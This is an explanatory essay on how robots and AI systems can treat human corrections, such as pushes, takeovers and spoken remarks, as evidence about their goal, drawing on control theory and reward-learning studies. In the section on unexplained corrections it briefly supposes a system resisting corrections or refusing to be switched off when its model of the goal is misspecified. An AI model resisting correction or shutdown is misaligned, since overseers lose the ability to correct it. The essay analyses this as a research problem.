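# Routing human corrections to an AI system's goal rather than its world state

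## Why a feedback system follows its target and resists a push

A feedback system measures some quantity, compares it with a target value, and acts to shrink the difference. A thermostat is the textbook example. If someone turns the dial up by two degrees, the furnace heats the room to the new target and keeps it there. If someone instead opens a window to cool the room, the thermostat registers the drop in temperature and the furnace runs longer, which offsets most of the cooling and raises the heating bill.

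Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a chapter from an engineering textbook, calls the dial setting the reference or setpoint and treats the heat that escapes through walls and open doors as a disturbance. A good controller should track the reference closely and be as insensitive as possible to disturbances. The setpoint is a simple case of a goal, meaning whatever a system steers toward; in other systems the goal is a written specification or a scoring rule. The actual temperature is part of the world state, the condition of whatever the system acts on. A correction is a human action meant to change what the system does or brings about. If a person makes a correction by changing the world state, it reaches the controller the same way a disturbance does, so a good controller tends to resist it.

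### The arithmetic of a push

Let y stand for how many degrees warmer the room is than it would be with the heating off, u for the warmth the heater contributes, and d for anything else that warms or cools the room, such as a draught. Then y = u + d. The simplest controller makes the heater's output proportional to the gap between the target r and the actual value: u = K(r − y). The number K, the gain, fixes how much heat the heater supplies per degree of gap. (A household thermostat only switches the furnace on and off, but the proportional version is easier to calculate and behaves the same way for present purposes.) Substituting one equation into the other gives

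y = (K·r + d) / (1 + K).

With K = 9, a target of 20 and no draught, the room settles at 18. If the target rises by 2, the room settles at 19.8, a rise of 1.8. If the target stays at 20 but a draught that would cool the unheated room by 2 degrees blows in, the room settles at 17.8, a fall of only 0.2.

A controller that receives only the gap between target and room temperature cannot distinguish a raised target from an opened window. In both cases the gap grows from 2 to 2.2 degrees and the heater's output rises from 18 to 19.8. The extra 1.8 degrees of heat warms the room if the target was raised, but replaces most of the heat lost through the window if the window was opened.

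Suppose the person at the window did want the room 2 degrees cooler. They could turn the dial down by about 2.2 degrees, or let in a draught strong enough to cool the room by 20 degrees if there were no controller. A better controller makes the window even less useful. At K = 99, changing the target by 2 degrees moves the room by 1.98 degrees, while a push of 2 degrees moves it by 0.02. Pearson describes the same effect in a car's cruise control. A one per cent slope slows a car with a fixed throttle by 5 mph, but slows it by only about 0.05 mph when a feedback loop with a gain of 100 adjusts the throttle.

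The arithmetic above ignores the time a room takes to warm up. Such delays can make a strongly reacting loop overshoot and then oscillate, so engineers can raise the gain only so far. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, plot one process that becomes unstable at a gain of 8. They also describe integral action, a standard way to counter a steady push without very high gain. It adds up the gap over time and keeps increasing the corrective effort while any gap remains. If the loop settles, the room reaches the target exactly, and a constant push that the heater can match has no lasting effect. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than eleven thousand industrial controllers, which found that 97 per cent of the regulatory ones used the family of methods that includes integral action.

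The claim that a single gain produces both effects holds strictly for controllers that receive only the gap. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) shows that for these controllers, the response to the target and the sensitivity to disturbances always add up to 1 (0.9 and 0.1 in the room with K = 9). This constraint doesn't apply to a controller that handles the target and the measurement separately. If it multiplies the dial setting by 10/9 before comparing it with the room, a turn of 2 degrees changes the room by exactly 2 degrees, and the draught still cools it by 0.2 degrees. So a designer can change how strongly a system responds to its target without changing how well it resists pushes. But no adjustment on the target side makes a push last. The designer has to lower K to do that, and the room then yields to the wind as readily as to the person, because d includes both.

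### World state, plan and goal

Unlike a thermostat, a robot or software agent has a plan, which is the sequence of steps it has worked out for getting from the world state to the goal. If a robot is sent to fetch a bottle from a shelf, sliding the bottle along the shelf changes the world state. Telling the robot to reach in from the left changes the plan, until the robot next has reason to compute a new one. To change the goal, a person has to get the robot to fetch something else, such as a jar, or nothing.

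A system that can replan can undo a push in more ways than a heater can. It can change its route or its grip and still finish its task. Robot developers advertise this ability, with good reason. Parada (2025) writes in *Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world* that if someone moves an item, Google DeepMind's robot model "quickly replans and carries on". Parada (2026) writes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that the model's successor tracks progress until the task is done and corrects itself when a step fails.

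Researchers test robots for the same ability. In one setting of *RobotAgentBench* (2026), a human hand moves the target product along the shelf just as the robot reaches for it, and the robot has to find and lift that same product. In *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), a humanoid had to get through a door while a person on the other side pulled it out of the robot's hand four times, then stood in the doorway. The robot waited for the person to move and finished the run in 65 seconds.

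Most people who move a bottle have no view on whether the robot should pick it up, and a robot that abandoned its task at every nudge would be useless. But some events that researchers classify as disturbances would be hard to tell from a correction. *LIBERO-Disturb*, the benchmark in *DiMuRe* (2026), includes nine kinds of disturbance. In one, an object the robot is carrying is returned to where it came from, and the robot's instruction stays in force. In a kitchen, a person who takes a cup out of the gripper and puts it back on its shelf may well mean that the cup should stay there. The simulated people in *Tripwire* (2026) close refrigerators and turn on taps, and the robot must then restore the state its task requires or adjust its plan. *From Perception to Symbolic Task Planning* (2026), which covers human-robot assembly, has the robots detect human intervention by comparing the parts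 still to be installed with the parts they expected to be left. Any mismatch triggers replanning, and the loop runs until every part is in place. Under that rule, if a worker removed a part on purpose, the robots would add it back to the list of parts to install.

The benchmarks can still serve as measures of robustness. They rest on the assumption that the original instruction is right, in which case the robot should resist the push. They don't address what a robot should do when the instruction is wrong and the push is the only sign of it.

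### Two remedies

The obvious fix is to give people a way to change the goal directly, and to get them to use it. The thermostat's dial is one such route, and a spoken instruction is another. According to Parada, the 2025 Gemini Robotics model monitors changes in its instructions as well as its surroundings, so a person can move a cup to make it replan or speak to give it a new goal. A goal update is an action that changes the goal itself, and a designated channel is a route that the designers have declared valid for sending goal updates. Industrial plants depend on this arrangement. Åström and Murray describe hierarchies in which high-level controllers send setpoints to simple loops connected to the valves and motors. Nobody sees a conflict in the lower loop resisting every disturbance while following every new setpoint.

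The weakness of this remedy is that a person has to know the channel exists and be able to express the wish in terms the channel accepts. Someone who sees a robot about to tip coffee over a laptop will grab the arm instead of using the channel.

The other remedy is to treat the grab as evidence about the goal. The system starts out unsure of what the person wants and infers it from what the person does. Some thermostats partly do this. Pearson notes that a thermostat with a motion detector can work out when anybody is home and learn from the pattern what temperature the household wants at each hour. In the most developed version of the idea, the assistance game, a human and a machine share one reward function that only the human knows at the start.

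People can correct the system in whatever way comes naturally, but the meaning of a correction becomes less certain. The designers define what a turn of the dial means, whereas a push could be a deliberate objection or an accidental bump.

### Reading a push as evidence

*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method for robot arms. Under the usual controllers, an arm that a person pushes off its path springs back once the person lets go. The paper's running example is an arm carrying a mug of coffee to a table.

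The goal here is a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes or actions and whose score the robot tries to maximize. The score is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable aspects of the robot's behaviour such as the height of the mug above the table or the length of the path. Losey and colleagues write this sum as θ·φ, where φ stands for the features and θ for their weights. They subtract a penalty for the effort the human spends on pushing, so that the robot does not come to rely on being steered. The robot knows the features, but only the human knows the weights.

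Suppose a straight path scores 1.0 for shortness and 0.2 for keeping the mug near the table, while a low path scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the person cares only about shortness, the second feature has a weight of 0 and the straight path wins by 1.0 to 0.7. If both features have a weight of 1, the low path wins by 1.6 to 1.2. Changing one number in θ changes this plan and will also change plans for other mugs and starting points.

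The robot does not know θ, so it holds a belief, which assigns a probability to each goal the person might have. In one simulation by Losey and colleagues, the robot starts with a probability of 0.1 that the person wants the mug carried low. To learn from a push, it needs to estimate how likely that push would be under each goal. Losey and colleagues model people as roughly sensible, so that for any given goal, pushes with better outcomes are exponentially more probable than pushes with worse ones. Under Bayes' rule, the new probability of each goal is its old probability multiplied by the likelihood of the push under that goal, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

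Suppose a downward push has a probability of 0.6 if the person wants the mug low and 0.1 if the person does not care (again, invented figures). After one push, the robot's belief that the person wants it low is

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.06 / 0.15 = 0.4.

A second push of the same kind raises the robot's belief from 0.4 to 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8. If the robot scores each path by its average reward over the goals it considers possible, the straight path still scores higher at a belief of 0.4, by 1.08 to 1.06. At 0.8, the low path scores higher, by 1.42 to 1.16. So the robot learns something from the first push but changes course only at the second, whereas with a goal update it would have changed course at the first.

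The same formula covers a robot that treats pushes as random disturbances. It assigns a push the same probability whatever the person wants, so the likelihoods cancel and the belief stays at 0.1 after any number of pushes, just as a thermostat's target stays the same when someone opens a window. In other cases, the result depends heavily on the likelihoods. If careless bumps have a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.1, the first push raises the belief only to 0.18. Someone has to choose these probabilities or estimate them from data, and a robot with the wrong ones will change its belief too little or too much when pushed.

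Any system that people correct while it runs, whether it moves a robot arm or manages a cloud server, raises the same questions. The first is how the system detects an edit. Pearson describes a house where the thermostat is on the other side of a wall from the ovens, so the owner freezes in his study when dinner bakes on a cold day. The second is whether the system attributes the edit to the user, a stranger, another program or nobody. The third is whether the edit changes the world state, the plan or the goal, and how far the change generalizes. A push on one mug might apply to that mug, to all hot drinks, or to everything the robot carries in that house. The last is what happens when the system misinterprets the edit. It may mistake a correction for a disturbance, in which case the person has to keep pushing. If it instead mistakes an accident for a correction, it acquires a goal that nobody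 chose and resists pushes away from that goal as firmly as it resisted pushes away from the old one.

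## A robot arm that learns from being pushed

Losey and colleagues built their method for a robot arm that carries cups around a table, and tested it with people who corrected the arm by hand. In their experiments, the same push could stop affecting the arm once the person let go, change the rest of the movement, or teach the robot something the person didn't intend.

### An arm that yields and springs back

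An arm that works beside people has to give way when someone touches it. The most common way to achieve this is impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper tied it to the point on its planned path where it should be at that moment. In the simplified version that Losey and colleagues used, the motors apply

u = K(q_planned − q) + B(v_planned − v),

where q is the position of the joints, v their velocity, K the stiffness of the spring and B the strength of the damper.

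Under a steady push, the arm settles where the spring's force balances the hand's, so the offset equals the force divided by the stiffness. In an invented example, a push of 20 newtons against a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre moves the arm 10 centimetres off its path. Halving the stiffness doubles the offset and makes the arm gentler to touch. Much as with the gain in the heated room, stiffness determines how far a push moves the arm, but at any stiffness above zero the offset shrinks to zero once the person lets go.

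Losey and colleagues list other ways an arm can respond to contact. It can stop, go limp so that the person can guide it, move along with the force, or change the timing of its path. In all of them, the robot returns to its original path afterwards, so a person who wants a mug carried low has to hold the arm down all the way to the table.

### From a push to new weights

The learning robot keeps the spring but lets a push change the path the spring is attached to. It starts with an estimate of the weights θ, plans the path that scores best under them, and follows that path with impedance control. When someone pushes the arm, the robot goes through four steps.

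First, it works out which path the person seems to want. The push acts at one moment, but a person who presses the arm down halfway across the table presumably doesn't want a single sharp dip. The robot therefore spreads the force along the planned path:

wanted path = planned path + μA⁻¹U.

Here U holds the force at the moment of contact and zeros everywhere else, μ sets the size of the change, and the matrix A links each point on the path to its neighbours. Changing the path this way is called path deformation. For example, a path might have fixed ends and three points between them. With the kind of matrix used in the experiments, a push that lowers the middle point by 10 centimetres also lowers the points on either side by 5. If A did not link the points, only the middle one would move.

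Second, the robot adds up each feature along the two paths, which gives the totals Φ(wanted) and Φ(planned). Third, it changes the weights by the rule

θ ← θ + α(Φ(wanted) − Φ(planned)).

Each feature's weight rises if the feature scores higher on the wanted path and falls if it scores lower. The number α sets how far one push can move the estimate. Fourth, the robot plans the best path under the new weights, and the spring pulls the arm towards it.

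The rule follows from the probability model in the previous section, after some simplification. For a candidate θ, the logarithm of the push's probability is roughly θ·(Φ(wanted) − Φ(planned)), minus a penalty for effort that does not depend on θ. The robot also favors values of θ near its current estimate, so it subtracts the squared distance from that estimate, divided by 2α. The θ that maximizes the total is the current estimate plus α times the difference in features.

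A robot that treats pushes as random disturbances has a uniform observation model. The first term is then constant, so the weights don't change and the arm returns to the same path. A robot under plain impedance control behaves exactly as if it used this model, even if its designers didn't choose it deliberately.

Some resistance is still useful. Losey and colleagues have the robot replan each path from the original starting point, not from wherever the person has just moved the arm. If it replanned from the arm's new position, the spring would never pull back and the person would feel nothing. The remaining resistance lets the person feel where the robot now plans to go, and so whether it needs another push.

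### Deforming the path or learning the objective

The robot could also stop after the first step and adopt the deformed path without learning from it. Losey and colleagues compared deformation alone with learning in a simulation where a robot carried coffee across a table and the simulated user wanted it to avoid a laptop. With deformation alone, each push changed only the nearby stretch of the path, so the user had to build the detour piece by piece. The learning robot used the same deformations to raise the weight on avoiding the laptop, and after four corrections it followed the user's preferred path by itself. Learning took fewer corrections and less effort. One sentence in the paper reverses the effort result, but the figure and the conclusion both support it.

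In the previous section's terms, deformation changes the plan, while learning changes the goal. A new weight also applies to parts of the path where the person never pushed the robot. In the paper's illustration, after someone pushes the robot away from one obstacle, it also stays farther from a second one later in its path.

The method keeps a single best guess at the weights, while a fuller calculation would track a probability for every possible goal. Losey and colleagues compared the two in a simple world where θ could only be 0 or 1. When the simulated person behaved as the model assumes, the normalized regret (the reward lost compared with the ideal path) was 0.55 for the fuller calculation and 0.62 for the single-guess method. The single-guess method had slightly higher regret, but it runs fast enough for a real arm to respond while the person is still touching it.

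Ten people then corrected a real seven-jointed arm when it tilted a cup, carried it too high, or passed it over a laptop. Each participant worked with a learning robot and with one that only had impedance control. Correcting the learning robot took significantly less force and less time in contact, and its movements came closer to the desired ones. On a seven-point scale, participants rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.10, against 1.70 for the other robot. They also found the learning robot less tiring to correct and more collaborative.

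Participants did not find the learning robot more predictable. They rated how easy each robot's responses were to anticipate, and the robot with plain impedance control scored 4.90 while the learning robot scored 4.70, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One participant reported that after a hard enough push, the learning robot seemed to "fall into another mode". Plain impedance control acts like a spring, which is easy to understand because it responds the same way every time. When the learning robot changes its weights, the whole remaining movement can change, and the robot doesn't show the person which weight has changed.

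The study was a fair test for 2021, when impedance control was the standard response to contact, but its conditions favoured learning. All ten participants had technical backgrounds, the robot had to learn only one weight per task, and the experimenters showed people the desired path and told them to teach it to the robot. Every push was a deliberate correction from someone assigned to teach the robot, so the study did not test whether the robot could tell a correction from a bump.

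### Learning more than the person meant

Even a deliberate push can teach the arm the wrong thing, because a push rarely changes only one feature. Suppose someone presses the arm down to bring a cup closer to the table. The push raises closeness to the table by 0.4, but it also twists the gripper, which raises the cup's tilt by 0.1. Both features' weights start at zero, and α is 0.5.

If the robot updates both weights, closeness gains 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and tilt gains 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The robot now carries the cup lower, as the person wanted, but also gives a slightly better score to paths that tip it. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. To undo it, the person has to twist the cup back by 0.1. If that twist also lifts the arm, reducing closeness by 0.04, the weight on closeness drops from 0.2 to 0.18. Correcting one weight can therefore make another less accurate, and the person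 may go back and forth between them for a while.

To fix this, they assume that each push is about one feature and update only the feature that changed most. In the example, the weight on closeness still rises by 0.2 and the weight on tilt stays at zero. The robot can still learn about tilt from a later push. But the assumption can fail when a push is clumsy. If a push lowers the cup by only 0.1 and tilts it by 0.4, the robot adds 0.2 to the weight on tilt and learns nothing about height, whereas updating both would at least have added 0.05 to the right weight.

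In simulation, the two rules performed identically for a user who pushed perfectly. Losey and colleagues then simulated a noisy user who wanted the cup lower but also tended to pull it towards their own body. When both weights updated together, this user had to correct the robot during 5.24 timesteps on average, and much of their correcting in the second half of the task was to undo what the robot had learned in the first. When the weights updated one at a time, the average fell to 3.56.

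Results with real people were more mixed. Twelve participants, eleven of them with technical backgrounds, taught an arm whose score depended on path length, height above the table and cup orientation. In one task, both height and orientation were wrong at the start, and updating one weight at a time left the robot with weights closer to the right ones. In the other task, only the height was wrong. The single-weight rule protected the orientation, which was already right, but did significantly worse at fixing the height. This could happen if a push turned the cup more than it lowered it, as in the example above, but the study did not isolate the cause.

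In both tasks, the single-weight rule produced fewer changes in the wrong direction, and participants said they had less to undo. But they knew which rule they were using, which may have influenced their ratings. The two rules did not differ significantly in how long or how hard people pushed, or in the overall quality of the movement. On this evidence, the single-weight rule makes teaching less erratic when several things are wrong, but doesn't reliably reduce the effort involved.

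Even a careful push can have side effects the person doesn't want. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries between them. The person can handle only one arm at a time, so pushing one arm away from an obstacle brings the arms closer together and squeezes the bag. The person will fix this with the next push, on the other arm. A robot that interprets each push separately infers from the first that the person wants the bag squeezed.

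Li and colleagues score the sequence as a whole. For each candidate set of weights θ, they add up the rewards of the intermediate paths, counting older ones less, and subtract a penalty for the total effort. They then compare this sum with the best that the same number of corrections could have achieved under θ. Weights that make the whole sequence look sensible become more probable. The comparison requires a slow search, so the robot runs it before the task for a sample of possible weights and looks up the results while the person is pushing. In tests with people, on a web simulation and with a real robot, the method did better than either treating each push separately or waiting to learn from the final path.

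### Saying why

In 2021 the robot had to guess what a push was about from the movement alone. The most direct change since then is that the person can now tell it. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) keeps the weighted features and the comparison between the two paths, and adds a language model that interprets what the person says while pushing. The language model identifies the features the remark is about and outputs a proposed change to their weights, along with a confidence estimate for that change.

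The update uses these outputs in two ways. A feature that the remark does not concern becomes much harder to change, and the more specific the remark, the more the robot relies on the proposed change instead of the push. Suppose the person in the earlier example mentions height but not how much to change it. The rule then reduces to the old one with a separate α for each feature. With α at about 0.5 for height and 0.005 for tilt, closeness gains 0.2 as before and tilt gains 0.0005 instead of 0.05. Unlike the rule that picks the largest change, this one can also learn two features from one push, or learn about tilt when the height changed more.

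In a simulated driving task with a traffic cone and a puddle, Abi Nader and colleagues measured the error in the learned weights at 0.59 for corrections alone and 0.08 for corrections with speech. In a simulated arm task, the error fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Marking the relevant features accounted for only part of this. Used without the proposed changes, it cut the driving error to 0.30 and left the arm's error at 0.10. Most of the remaining gain came from the language model's own estimate of how the weights should change, and in simulation that estimate did about as well without the push in the update. (The language model still received a description of what the push had changed.)

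The push mattered more in a test with 15 ordinary drivers at a steering wheel. They said things like "move to the right lane", which corresponds to none of the robot's features. Combining push and speech gave significantly lower error than either alone. Participants found the combination more understandable and collaborative than pushing alone, but the differences in ease of use and predictability were not significant, so predictability remained unresolved, as it had in 2021. Speech is also slow for urgent corrections, such as stopping a cup from spilling, because recording, transcription and two calls to the language model take roughly three to six seconds per correction.

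Language can also change the list of features. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), spoken corrections lead the robot to add a missing feature, broaden one that is too specific or ignore one that is irrelevant. Losey and colleagues had assumed the robot already knew every feature that mattered. A correction that no known feature explains is a separate problem.

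### Other clues in a correction

Pushing a robot arm is a poor way to tell it about the objects around it. Dragging the arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) instead have the robot repeat exactly the same motion while the person moves objects in a virtual scene until the motion becomes acceptable. Since the motion stays fixed, only the moved objects can explain why it became acceptable.

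Ngui and colleagues tried this on a table where a cup stood next to the laptop and only the laptop mattered. None of their models could learn this from corrections to the arm; they all learned to avoid the area around both objects. When the laptop moved and the cup stayed, one model learned approximately the right rule. The researchers generated the corrections themselves and have not yet tested how people choose between moving the robot and moving the scene.

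Here the system treats a change in the world state as evidence about the goal. Someone who puts a cup back on its shelf would need a robot to treat that change the same way. But this robot only has to interpret the change, because the teaching session has already established that someone is correcting it.

The timing of a correction is informative too. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang (2026) used 876 corrections from 120 people to train models of what they valued. Some of the training data compared the person's path with the one it replaced. The rest relied on the assumption that the robot's behaviour had been getting worse just before the person intervened, in some versions after first improving. Models trained on the path comparisons were good at inferring where the person wanted the robot to go, and models trained on the moments before the intervention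 were good at predicting when people would correct it. Models trained on both did well at both tasks, including for people whose data was not used in training.

Wang treats the corrected path as better than what the robot was about to do, without assuming that it is what the person ideally wants. The 2021 rule also compares the two paths, but the distinction matters a great deal for the many later systems that learn by imitating what the person did. In *ROVE* (2026), people take over humanoid robots, which are so hard to steer that the takeovers are often hesitant or wrong. A robot that copies them also picks up the hesitation, so the method learns which behaviour is worth keeping. *BEE* (2026) addresses a problem similar to the twisted cup. A model predicts how a person would correct the robot and how consistent people are in each direction of movement. The robot has to stay close to the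 corrections where people agree, and has more freedom where they vary. This filters corrections less strictly than updating a single feature, but the robot needs enough corrections to learn where people are consistent.

### Robots without a list of weights

The largest change since 2021 is that many researchers now work with robots controlled by vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models don't rely on hand-written features, so they can attempt tasks for which nobody has written any. But they also contain no weight for height or tilt that a push could adjust.

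They may not register the push as a push. According to *TATIC* (2026), current models of this type rely mainly on images and language and do not explicitly model force. In *Tripwire*'s real-robot tests, when a person blocked the arm or moved the object it was reaching for, the learned policy alone succeeded in at most 3 of 10 setups. With a program that watches for such events and pauses the robot, it succeeded in 5 to 7, about as often as when nobody interfered. The program still handles the interference as a disturbance. In one run, a hand took away the towel the robot was about to hang, and the arm waited until the towel was back and then hung it.

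One way to make a correction last is to retrain the model on what people did when they took over. The model then associates particular movements with particular scenes, so the correction may not carry over when the scene changes. Two methods from 2026 leave the model unchanged and keep the correction outside it.

Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) describe the simpler one in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*. A person watches a failed attempt and writes one sentence, such as an instruction to move further down between the first and second seconds. A language model translates the sentence into a direction, a size and a time window, and the robot adds that correction to its movements every time it attempts the task. After the researchers had moved the base of a real robot, one sentence per failing run raised its success at picking and placing a familiar object from 10 in 30 to 30 in 30. Success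 at folding a shirt and stacking boxes stayed at 0 in 30.

A nudge can fix a movement that is a few centimetres short, but it can't direct the robot to a different bowl or supply a missing step. Among the instructions that two such models failed in simulation, more than 70 per cent had failures that a nudge can't fix. Kwon and colleagues describe their correction as replayed, "never learned". Like path deformation, it changes the movement but not the goal. When it was replayed on all 50 attempts at one simulated microwave task, it rescued 5 of 9 failures but spoiled 8 of 41 successes.

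*OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a goal update. When the robot is about to fail, a person takes control, shows it a better movement and explains why, for instance that a mug should stay upright while the robot puts it on a plate. A model that handles images and language turns this into a small program that defines when the correction applies, such as during placement, and what to penalize, such as the angle of the mug. The program also includes a term that keeps the robot making progress on its task.

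The system then checks the program against the recording. The cost has to be higher just before the person took over than during the correction, and the program has to trigger before the takeover. If the program fails either check, the model revises it. Once it passes, whenever the program triggers, the robot generates several next movements, predicts where each would move the objects, and executes the one with the lowest cost. The underlying model stays unchanged, and the correction adds to the robot's goal only when the program triggers.

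In a simulated task of placing a mug in a coffee machine, this method reached 84 per cent success after eight corrections, while retraining on people's movements reached 28 per cent with at least as many corrections. In another test, the system learned from a single correction to avoid a steam handle, and it prevented the collision in all 10 new scenes. On real robots, with three to six corrections per task, the average share of each task completed was 61.0 per cent, against 35.1 per cent for the next best method. But when objects had moved within a familiar scene, the difference from the uncorrected model was not statistically significant.

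Losey and colleagues let a person change the goal just by pushing the robot arm. The newer system requires the person to take the controls, demonstrate, explain, and label the type of correction. In return, a few corrections can apply to objects the person never saw the robot handle and rooms they never saw it in. The explanation also narrows down what the movement was for, which makes unintended learning less likely, but it can still happen. The checks establish only that the program fits the recorded takeovers, and Bahety and colleagues acknowledge that it may still miss what the person intended in other situations. The program can also express only spatial relations between things the robot can see, so a correction about how hard the gripper squeezed the mug would have to become one about where the mug was.

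## Corrections whose reason the robot cannot represent

The rule that learns from a push can only change the weights of features the robot already has. Suppose a robot scores how close a cup stays to the table but has no feature for whether the cup is upright. It picks up a cup at an angle, and someone twists the gripper to straighten it. The twist raises uprightness by 0.4 and closeness to the table by 0.1 (both figures are invented). The cup moves closer because it is hard to turn a robot's wrist without leaning on the arm.

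A robot that represents both features could update only the weight on uprightness, the feature that changed most. If it represents only closeness, it can update only that weight, and with α at 0.5 it adds 0.05. Its new path runs lower, though the person didn't ask for that, and the cup is still tilted, so the person twists it again. After four twists the weight on closeness has risen by 0.2, as much as if the person had deliberately pressed the cup 0.4 closer to the table.

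This is a case of misspecification, a mismatch between reality and the system's model, because the person's true goal is not among those the robot considers. Tracking a probability for every goal it does consider doesn't help. Suppose the twist has a probability of 0.003 if the person wants the cup low and 0.001 if they don't care. Both are tiny because neither goal gives anyone a reason to twist. But Bayes' rule uses only their ratio, so a belief of 0.1 that the person wants the cup low rises to 0.25, just as it would if the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.2. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) points out that such methods work out which goal is correct without considering whether any of them is.

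### Measuring how well the known features fit

Their remedy uses a number that most earlier methods hold fixed. In the model of people as roughly sensible, the parameter β sets how much more probable better pushes are than worse ones:

P(push | θ, β) ∝ exp(β · (θ·Φ(wanted) − λ‖push‖²)).

Here λ is the penalty on effort. If one push scores 1 higher than another inside the brackets, it is about 20 times as probable at β = 3, 2.7 times as probable at β = 1, and equally probable at β = 0. Bobu and colleagues estimate β from the person's behaviour and use it as a measure of confidence. A high value means some known goal makes the push look sensible. If β is low for every goal, the push looks random under all of them.

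Ideally the robot would hold a belief over every combination of θ and β, but that takes too long to compute while someone is holding the arm. The faster method looks at wasted effort. The robot deforms its path as before and notes how its known features change. It then works out the smallest push that would have changed them by the same amount, and compares the two:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖push‖² − ‖smallest push‖²)).

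The hat marks an estimate, and k is the number of dimensions of the push, which is 7 for an arm with seven joints. With λ = 1, someone who presses almost straight down to lower the cup might use 10 units of squared effort where 9 would have been enough, which gives a β̂ of 3.5. The person twisting the gripper also uses 10 units, but 1 unit would have lowered the cup just as far, so β̂ is about 0.4.

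These values mean little without a comparison, so the researchers recorded pushes whose purpose they knew. They fitted one distribution of β̂ to the pushes that the robot's features could explain and another to the rest. The robot uses these distributions to calculate p, which is roughly the probability that a known feature explains the new push, and scales the update by it:

θ ← θ + α·p·(Φ(wanted) − Φ(planned)).

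This is the ordinary rule when p is 1, and the robot learns nothing when p is 0. At p = 0.1, each twist of the gripper adds 0.005 to the weight on closeness instead of 0.05.

### Tests with people

The recorded pushes came from 12 people, who corrected the arm's distance from the table, its distance from their own body, or the angle of the cup. The arm did not learn during these runs, so the researchers could calculate β̂ for the same push with and without the relevant feature in the robot's model. β̂ was significantly higher when the model included the feature. It was near zero for pushes the model could not explain, but those pushes still noticeably changed the features the model did include, so a robot using the ordinary rule would have learned from them.

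Bobu and colleagues then had 12 participants teach a robot that carried the cup too high or at the wrong angle. Each participant corrected both faults under both learning rules, with and without the relevant feature on the robot's list. When the feature was missing, the confidence rule kept the robot's behaviour significantly closer to the desired behaviour, and its weights shifted less. When the feature was on the list, the two rules did not differ significantly, so the added caution did no measurable harm.

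Participants reported less unintended learning under the confidence rule, but they didn't rate the robot significantly higher for completing the task or for understanding how they wanted it done. This is to be expected, since the rule stops the robot from learning something false about height but can't teach it to hold the cup upright.

The confidence estimate can also be wrong. In another test, 12 people guided the arm through the whole movement, from a shelf to the table and past a laptop. The robot had features for efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop, but none for distance from the person. When people kept the cup away from their own bodies, the robot's confidence was low for every goal. But when the movement began from a different position, some of the paths that avoided the person also stayed well clear of the laptop. From one of these, the robot inferred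 with high confidence that the person cared about distance from the laptop. A longer list of features would make such coincidences more likely, because more goals could happen to fit. Bobu and colleagues consider this a fundamental problem and see no solution except more, and more varied, human input.

### What happens to an unexplained push

When p is close to zero, the weights barely change, so the planner produces almost the same path as before and the arm returns to it. The person who straightened the cup sees it tilt again, because the robot has in effect treated the push as a random disturbance. The confidence estimate lets the robot decide for each push whether to learn from it or resist it.

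For robots that assist people at close quarters, Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot can dismiss corrections it can't explain and carry on with its task. That is better than lowering a cup that nobody wanted lower. But if the push was deliberate, it was evidence that something was wrong with the goal, and the robot discards that evidence. The dismissed corrections will often be about things the designers failed to anticipate, and those are the corrections the robot most needs. The stakes are higher when the correction is an attempt to switch a system off, since the system may refuse if the true goal isn't among those it considers possible.

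For tasks that a person and a robot do together, Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot stop and ask when its confidence is below a threshold for every goal. This lets the robot respond to the fact that something is wrong without guessing what. Each false alarm interrupts the task, which is easier to justify when the arm is holding hot coffee over a laptop than when it is holding a dry sponge. The robot must also be able to use the answer, and it can't if the person says "keep it upright" and it has no feature for uprightness.

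### Teaching the missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot asks the person for several "feature traces" when β̂ falls below a threshold. For each trace, the person moves the robot's arm from a place where the missing feature is strong to a place where it is weak. To teach the robot about the laptop, the person starts with the arm above the laptop and draws it away until the distance feels comfortable.

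People are unreliable at putting numbers on their preferences, but a trace only requires them to get the order right. A trace with 20 recorded positions gives 190 pairs in which the earlier position should have the higher value. A small neural network learns a value φ for each position s, using the model

P(s ranks above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))).

In training, the network also learns to give all the starting points similar values, and likewise all the end points. The robot then adds the network to its list of features with a weight of zero. It goes back to the push it couldn't explain and applies the ordinary update to the new feature, so the push changes the goal instead of being discounted.

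In tests on a real arm, with traces from an expert, the method produced rewards that generalized better than rewards learned directly from demonstrations, and it needed less input from the person. The network had trouble learning from positions and orientations together because the two were correlated in the data, so the researchers trained it on one or the other. With the tilted cup, someone would therefore have to know in advance that the missing feature concerns orientation. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to robots that start with no features. The extended method usually outperformed learning from demonstrations alone, but the results were less clear when novices had taught the features in a simulator.

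Learned features are also limited to the information the network receives. Ngui and colleagues, who extended feature traces to movements of objects, tested a preference for avoiding the laptop only when the robot is carrying an open cup. The 2020 method receives no information about whether a cup is open, so it learned the same avoidance for open and closed cups. Two of the newer models receive this information, and after also being trained on examples in which the person had no preference, they had almost no error with the closed cup. But the researchers had specified by hand which properties an object could have, such as being open, fragile or hot, so the robot still can't represent a reason that depends on a property missing from that list.

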